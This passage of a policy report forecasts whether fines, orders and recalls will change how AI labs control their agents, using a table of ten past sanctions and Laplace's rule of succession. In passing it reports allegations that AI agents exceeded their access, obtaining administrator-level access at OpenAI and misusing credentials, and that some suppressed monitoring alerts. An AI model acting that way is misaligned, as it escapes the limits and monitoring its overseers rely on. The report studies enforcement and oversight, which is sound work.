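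The economic model also contradicts the common worry about powerful labs. If the lab got 80% of the gain from each deal instead of half, its ceiling would rise from 25 units to 64, because it could charge more for being safe. This result depends on customers knowing how safe the AI model is when they negotiate. Real customers often can't tell, and a lab in a strong bargaining position could then charge for a reassuring certificate instead of actual safety.

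The paper assumes perfect enforcement, meaning that a regulator can audit firms properly and back the audit with fines large enough that firms comply. Unlike the firm in the first section, firms in the model cannot buy paperwork to reduce a fine. If paperwork reduced fines by 75%, a fine of 4 would have the same effect as a fine of 1, one row up in the table, and the lab would cut its training from 25 to 10.

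The results also call for caution because the model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice to a customer, and leaves out catastrophes. It assumes that firms are identical and make the product safer only by training the AI, whereas a real deployer can also limit an agent's permissions. An extension that makes the lab liable for accidents gives similar results, presumably because the access fee adjusts. If so, who is legally liable matters less than it seems, at least where customers can really negotiate. The suppliers of consent banners hardly responded to France's cookie fines, which suggests that website owners could not negotiate with them or did not try.

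### Insurers

Insurers could put more pressure on labs than small deployers can. An insurer that covers 1,000 shops could refuse to cover agents that have no payment limit, or charge more to cover a model with a poor record. It would also have a strong reason to watch the labs, because one faulty update could cause claims all at once from every customer using that model. Clifford Chance, a law firm, discusses a proposal to make deployers of certain high-risk systems buy insurance or pay into a common compensation fund.

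Experience with insurance against hacking is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often direct the response to a breach and try to keep the findings out of later lawsuits. Some told technical investigators not to recommend improvements, since a written list of weaknesses could help the other side in court. If insurers handled agent failures the same way, the lab might never receive the details its engineers need to fix the model.

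Insurance also works better for compensation than for fines. Britain's financial regulator does not let firms insure against its fines, because the fines are meant to fall on the firm itself. A ban like this keeps the penalty with the deployer, but it leaves insurers with no reason to press for safeguards that would help the deployer avoid the fine.

### Reporting a model to the regulator

A deployer that can't persuade a lab to fix its model may be able to report the problem to a regulator. Mätzler notes that the EU's AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on other companies' models, along with separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A company like Cursor could use the channel to report that a model keeps misusing credentials. The AI Office could then demand an explanation from the lab, and could fine it 3% of its turnover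 if it refused to answer.

Reporting the lab to the AI Office would avoid most of the obstacles in contracts, because the penalty would no longer have to pass through the deployer. Companies may be slow to do this, since they depend on the lab for their main product and may compete with its agents. The AI Office would also need enough staff to follow up on the reports.

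## What the cases have in common and the forecasts they support

The effects of ten sanctions against Facebook, Twitter, Google, Tesla, Cruise, Waymo, OpenAI and Replika's developer can now be judged. Two clearly led to a lasting change in a product: the French cookie fines and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. In both cases the authority specified something the product had to do, and anyone could check whether it did. If the next sanction is like these ten, it has roughly a one-in-four chance of producing a lasting change. This report forecasts a 45% chance that a frontier lab will come under a binding order over its agents' conduct by the end of 2027, and only about a 10% chance that such an order will have produced a lasting and independently confirmed change by the end of 2028.

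### The cases side by side

Each row covers one sanction rather than one company, because Facebook and Twitter each came under two FTC orders. The case in the last row is still open.

| Case | Sanction | Fine against yearly revenue | Named a product behaviour? | Who checked | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2011 | Consent order | No fine | No | Assessor | Little that outsiders could see | No |
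| Facebook, 2012 | Consent order | No fine | No | Assessor | Little; apps kept receiving friends' data | No |
| Facebook, 2019 | Fine and consent order | 9% | In a few clauses | Assessor, who must run tests | Facial recognition removed, data controls built | In part |
| Google and Facebook cookies, 2021 | Fines with daily penalties | Under 0.1% | Yes | CNIL, with a browser | Refusal buttons | Yes |
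| Twitter, 2022 | Fine and consent order | 3% | In part | Assessor; any user for the login rule | Staff defended an existing limit on access | Uncertain; X wants the order ended |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Suspension, later a fine | 1.58%, annulled | Yes | Garante | Notices, objection forms, age checks | Apparently |
| Replika in Italy, 2023 | Suspension, later a fine | €5m, revenue unknown | Yes | Garante | Age check | Check still poor in 2025 |
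| Cruise, 2023 | Suspension, later fines | Under 0.01%, for GM | No | NHTSA | One software fix | Service closed |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | Recall | No fine | In part | NHTSA | Stricter driver monitoring | Unknown; inquiry open |
| Waymo school buses, 2025 | Recall | No fine | Yes | NHTSA, a school district | Software | Violations continued |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Lawsuits pending | None yet | Not yet | Mainly OpenAI | More monitoring, faster stopping | Too early |

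The size of a fine is a poor guide to what changed. Apart from Cruise's, the cookie fines were the smallest of the large companies' fines relative to revenue, yet they produced the clearest result. Facebook's fine, 9% of its revenue, produced removals and a data control that outsiders can't easily test. The amount may still matter, but these cases can't isolate its effect because no two authorities made the same demand with different fines.

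Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states suggests how money and precise terms can work together. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta settled less than ten days after a trial began, while denying the allegations. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), teenagers won't be able to turn off the new time limits, and the apps will mute notifications during school hours. The threat of a huge payment probably got Meta to accept these terms, and the terms themselves will change the apps. Bansal and Hendrix also cite people who doubt that much will change, and it is too early to add the case to the table.

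A penalty that continues until the company complies seems to work faster than a penalty for past conduct. ChatGPT was back in Italy within a month. In a similar case, the US government used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, added safeguards and got the restrictions lifted, all within 18 days. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new safeguards. The case is missing from the table because the government was worried about what users could do with the models, not about what an agent had done.

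Waymo is an exception to this pattern. Its recall concerned a specific behaviour that cameras on school buses could record, but violations continued after every car had the new software. Recognising a school bus is harder than adding a refusal button to a website, because the car has to do it in every kind of street and light, and sometimes has to rely on a remote worker. Most safeguards for AI agents also have to work across many different situations.

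Cruise is also an exception, because it received the harshest sanction and ended up with no driverless service to improve. OpenAI has announced more runtime safeguards than any other company in the table but has not yet paid anything, which fits the view that the accident itself prompted the safeguards.

### From a count to a probability

Forecasting from a reference class means finding similar past cases, counting how often the event happened in them, and then adjusting for what is different this time. People who start with the details of a single case tend to forget how often similar cases turn out differently.

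With few cases, the plain fraction is a bad estimate. If something has happened in none of three cases, 0/3 implies that it never will. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a correction in the eighteenth century, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Suppose every success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely before the first case. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the weight on each possible rate *p* is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). The average of *p* with those weights is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so no successes in three cases gives 1/5, or 20%.

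A sanction counts as a success here if the product then behaved as the authority wanted, somebody outside the company could confirm this, and nobody has reported a reversal. The cookie fines and the ChatGPT suspension meet all three conditions. Facebook in 2019, Twitter in 2022 and Tesla are doubtful, and the other five fail. Counting only the two clear successes in ten cases, Laplace's rule gives (2+1)/(10+2), or 25%. Under the rule's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 8% and 47%, so 25% is only a rough starting estimate.

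The answer also depends on judgements about individual cases.

| How the cases are counted | Successes | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clear successes | 2 of 10 | 25% |
| Tesla's stricter monitoring also counts | 3 of 10 | 33% |
| All three doubtful cases count | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| ChatGPT fails, because its first age check relied on what users typed | 1 of 10 | 17% |
| Each unsuccessful or doubtful case gets half weight | 2 of 6 | 38% |
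| Only sanctions that clearly named a product behaviour | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The remaining sanctions | 0 of 6 | 13% |

The half weights roughly correct for failures becoming better known than successes. Twitter's 2011 order is well known because intruders got in again, and an order that worked would have drawn less press coverage. If a failure is twice as likely to become famous as a success, each failure in the sample should count half as much. Companies also tend to improve after an unusually bad year, which biases the count toward successes.

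The last two rows support the idea that naming a behaviour helps, but with so few cases, recoding one success as a failure would cut the 50% to 33%. The ten cases also aren't independent, because Facebook appears three times and the FTC wrote four of the orders. Dividing the cases differently would also change the estimate. Treating Waymo's construction-zone recall as an eleventh case, and a failure, gives 3/13, or 23%.

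For events that could happen at any time, each year can serve as a case. The US government restricted a released AI model in one of the four years from 2023 to 2026, so the estimated chance of a restriction in the next year is 2/6, or 33%. The chance of a year without one is 4/6, and after one such year, the chance of another rises to 5/7. The estimated chance of at least one restriction over two years is therefore 1 − (4/6 × 5/7), or 52%.

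### Eight forecasts

The probabilities in the last two columns are this report's own estimates, based on both counting and judgement. A difference of five percentage points between two of them means little. "Lab" means frontier lab throughout.

| Event | Test | Base rate | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding order over agents | A court or authority in the US, UK or EU requires a lab to do or stop something because of what its agents did. Settlements count; requests for information don't | 60% in 17 months, 80% in 29 | 45% | 65% |
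| Measurable runtime requirement | Such an order includes a duty that a tester could check on the running system, such as a stop time, logging or no internet access | 50% of orders | 25% | 40% |
| Fine above 1% of revenue | A lab has to pay, or agrees to pay, a public authority more than 1% of its group's revenue for the previous year over the behaviour of an AI model or agent. Later appeals don't matter | 50% of fines | 10% | 25% |
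| First EU fine on a model provider | The European Commission announces a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | 50% in 17 months, 75% in 29 | 15% | 40% |
| Independent verification | An outside body publishes a detection rate and a stop time that it measured itself on a lab's internal systems | 14% | 30% | 50% |
| Repeat violation | The authority behind an order over agents formally accuses the lab of breaking it, or a court finds that it did | 17% within two years of an order | 1% | 5% |
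| US restriction on another lab's model | The US government orders a lab other than Anthropic to restrict or withdraw a released model | 33% a year, for any lab | 20% | 30% |
| Lasting change | An outsider confirms a change that an order over agents required, and it is still in place a year later | 25% of sanctions | Under 1% | 10% |

The base rate for a binding order comes from how quickly authorities acted in eight cases where the problem, or the investigation of it, has a known starting date. In five of them (Cruise, ChatGPT, Waymo, the cookie banners and Facebook's Cambridge Analytica case), authorities imposed a binding duty within 17 months, the time between the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and the end of 2027. Twitter's 2009 break-ins and Tesla's Autopilot took between 17 and 29 months, and Twitter's misuse of phone numbers took 31. Five of eight supports a forecast of 60%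 by the end of 2027, and seven of eight supports 80% by the end of 2028.

Those figures are too high because all eight cases ended in a sanction, so they measure only how fast authorities act when they do act. OpenAI is also contesting California's suit, and the FTC may focus more on other issues. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) describes the FTC's inquiry as being about possible harm to consumers, so a settlement might never mention agents.

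However, an order could come about in many ways. The FTC's investigation reaches beyond the two best-known labs, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Another serious incident could also lead to an emergency order within days. The eight state suits raise the chance of an order less than eight independent suits would. The states filed separately, but their suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). If each suit had an independent 10% chance of producing an order by the end of 2027, the chance of at least one would be 57%. If the same arguments decide all eight, the chance stays close to 10%.

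**What the order would require.** Seven of the 14 FTC data security orders issued after the LabMD ruling (50%) required logging and monitoring. OpenAI has made it easier to write specific requirements into an order by publishing figures such as its 35-second stop. The estimated probability of an order with such requirements is therefore slightly more than half the probability of any order.

**A large fine.** The forecast assumes a 25% chance that a lab faces a qualifying fine or payment by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If a lab does, the forecast assumes a 40% chance that the sum exceeds 1% of its revenue. Six fines in the table have a known size relative to revenue, counting Google's and Facebook's cookie fines separately, and three of them exceeded 1%. The rule of succession turns three of six into an estimate of 4/8, or 50%. The forecast uses a lower figure because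 these are famous fines, and ordinary ones are smaller.

California's penalties could reach 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue only if the court counted something other than incidents as violations. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so eighty incidents would cost $400,000. If ChatGPT's $2 billion a month in the spring of 2026 were OpenAI's entire revenue, 1% of a year's revenue would be $240 million. Reaching that amount would take 48,000 violations by both entities. A court that counted each misled user as a violation would easily reach that number. A settlement with many states over ChatGPT and teenagers might also reach 1%, and is the most likely way for this forecast to come true in 2028.

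**The first EU fine.** The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act also let the Commission itself fine technology companies. The first fine under the Digital Markets Act came 13 months after its main duties took effect, and the first under the Digital Services Act came after 27 months. One of the two laws had therefore led to a fine within 17 months, which gives a forecast of 50%, and both had within 29 months, which gives 75%.

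Past cases suggest a slower timeline. The Commission took 13 months from opening its first cases under the Digital Markets Act to fining Apple and Meta, and 24 months to fine X under the Digital Services Act. If the first AI Act proceedings open around the turn of the year, as Bloomberg has reported they may, a 13-month case would end in a fine in early 2028, just after the first deadline, and a 24-month case around the end of that year.

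The AI Office also seems to be in no hurry. An official told Tech Policy Press that the Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Office is small, though Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to its staff. Uuk reports that civil society groups were pressing EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

A fine for withholding documents could come sooner than one over safety, because it needs less technical proof, but it might also be smaller. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says such fines are capped at 1% of turnover, although Article 101 of the Act appears to allow 3%. If Lawfare is right, a fine for withholding documents could satisfy the forecast about the EU but not the one about 1% of revenue.

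**Independent verification.** Nobody appears to have published a test of the controls running inside Facebook or Twitter under any of their four FTC orders, or of OpenAI's new internal safeguards. Zero of these five cases gives a starting estimate of 1/7, or 14%. The forecast is much higher because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and because METR and Redwood Research have already investigated an incident at OpenAI with the company's cooperation. It isn't higher than that because it counts only published measurements, and a lab could easily pass an audit whose results stay confidential.

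Three of the four FTC orders eventually led to an accusation that the company had broken them, which puts the estimate for a repeat violation at 4/6, or 67%. But the accusations took 3, 7 and 11 years. None came within two years, so the estimate for that period is 1/6, or 17%. Most orders over agents would be less than two years old at the end of 2028, so the low number in the table is weak evidence of whether labs will obey. A lab that signs a 20-year order in 2027 will more likely than not face an accusation eventually.

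The forecast for a restriction on another lab's model excludes Anthropic, which the 33% base rate includes. The government has also used a gentler method than an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If labs comply with such requests, officials will rarely need to issue an order.

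A 45% chance of an order by the end of 2027 and a 25% success rate give an 11% chance of a lasting change. A lab can change its software quickly, which raises the estimate, but an order issued late in 2027 would leave barely enough time for the change to last a year.

### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts cover the same questions, and some cover much weaker events than their titles suggest. Manifold's play-money market *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* stood at 63% in May 2026, while the estimate above for a first EU fine by the end of 2027 is 15%. Most of the gap arises because Manifold counts a formal request for information as an enforcement action. The AI Office sent such requests in August, so the market's event has probably already happened.

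The closest match is a forecast from the company FutureSearch, which asked whether the US government would restrict another lab's released model as it restricted Anthropic's. It put the probability at 12% by the end of 2026, 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of 2027. FutureSearch argued that Anthropic's case was unusual. Anthropic had refused to patch or withdraw its models after a demonstration that people could bypass their protections, and it was already in court with the government, while other labs were cooperating. FutureSearch expected the risk to grow as more capable models appeared.

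FutureSearch made this forecast before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The attack was the sort of event that might have triggered another order, but none seems to have followed in the four and a half months since. That is the main reason for putting the probability by the end of 2027 at 20% instead of 30%.

The median expert surveyed for Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 25% chance by 2028, and 50% by 2030, that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The 45% for a binding order is higher than the experts' 25% mainly because it covers orders issued after something has gone wrong, which governments find easier to justify. Some of the experts similarly argued that governments usually regulate how a product is used, not whether a company may release it. Another reason for the difference is that the survey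 closed on 10 June, two days before the order against Anthropic.

Several markets are too thinly traded to tell us much. Manifold's *Will a G7 data authority fine a major AI agent provider* showed a 26% chance of a fine above $100 million by the end of 2026 for privacy violations by agents, but only one person had traded. Orrery's *OpenAI criminally charged in the US in 2026?* recorded a price of 27% on the betting site Polymarket in August, with $86 available to trade and a gap of 34 cents between the best offers to buy and sell, so a hundred dollars could have moved the price. Manifold's *Will a US entity force OpenAI to delete any mainline GPT models* showed a 13% chance in December 2025, but it was about penalties for misusing data, so it has little bearing on agents.

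### Why labs may do better than the record

The best reason for optimism is that a lab's interests are closer to the regulator's than Facebook's or Google's were. Facebook wanted developers to have its users' data, and Google earned more when people accepted cookies. A lab gains nothing when its agents break into another company, and they may break into its own systems too. The California Attorney General alleges that swarms of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. If so, OpenAI needs containment to protect its own research, whatever a court decides.

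Staff may push in the same direction. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to an irreversible loss of control. Engineers who believe this have a stronger motive to build monitors than engineers had to build cookie banners. Engineers at AI labs are also hard to replace. In Johnson's study of workplace safety, publicity about penalties improved conditions only where workers were organised enough to use it.

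Labs can also change their products unusually fast, and if one fix fails, they can try another the next week. Waymo can do this too, but its cars still drove into closed lanes, so speed helps only if someone can tell whether the fix worked.

A lab that accepts a costly safeguard also has a reason to want its rivals to adopt it. On the day it settled, Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt its new limits, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Boone reports that OpenAI has similarly promised to work on industry-wide safety standards. One settlement could therefore become a template for several labs.

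If these advantages raised the success rate of an order from 25% to 60%, the chance of a lasting change by the end of 2028 would rise from 11% to 27%, before accounting for the short time available. Such an increase seems most plausible for containment during tests, where the lab itself has a lot to lose. It is much less plausible when the harm falls on a deployer's customers or on teenagers who use a chatbot.

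### Why labs may do worse

Competition could outweigh all of this. OpenAI's monitoring takes about a fifth more computing power, and a lab that expects a rival to overtake it within weeks may decide that the rival's progress is a bigger danger than its own agents. Labs can also easily avoid making public promises. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, 96 forecasters gave a 10% chance that one of the three chief executives would commit to specific limits, and the page lists the lack of incentives as a reason.

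Verification is weaker here than in any of the successful cases. The CNIL needed only a browser to check compliance, but almost nobody outside an AI lab knows how many times the lab has lost control of its agents. According to Rijo, California says OpenAI had publicly reported just 27 such incidents when it admitted to more than 80. The two counts may use different definitions, and Smalley cites OpenAI's statement that it has set up a framework for finding and disclosing more incidents. But if the state is right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents, and the larger number came out only because an authority with subpoena power asked.

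A lab that had to pay for each incident would also have a reason to look less hard for incidents. They would be even easier to miss if the lab's agents could suppress monitoring alerts, as some of OpenAI's could.

Politics may also undo an order before it has time to work. The FTC set aside its Rytr order within two years, X hopes to end its own order 16 years early, and a future FTC chair could drop an order over agents just as quickly. European regulators face pressure from abroad over their fines, because large fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, according to Fortune. New federal law might make enforcement more stable, but in July the 820 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of any such statute or order in 2026 at only 21%.

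If these pressures cut the success rate to 10%, the chance of a lasting change by the end of 2028 would fall to about 5%. The risk of reversal also depends on who issues the order. The FTC's commissioners can vote to drop one of their own orders, but a lab would have to persuade a judge to lift a California injunction.
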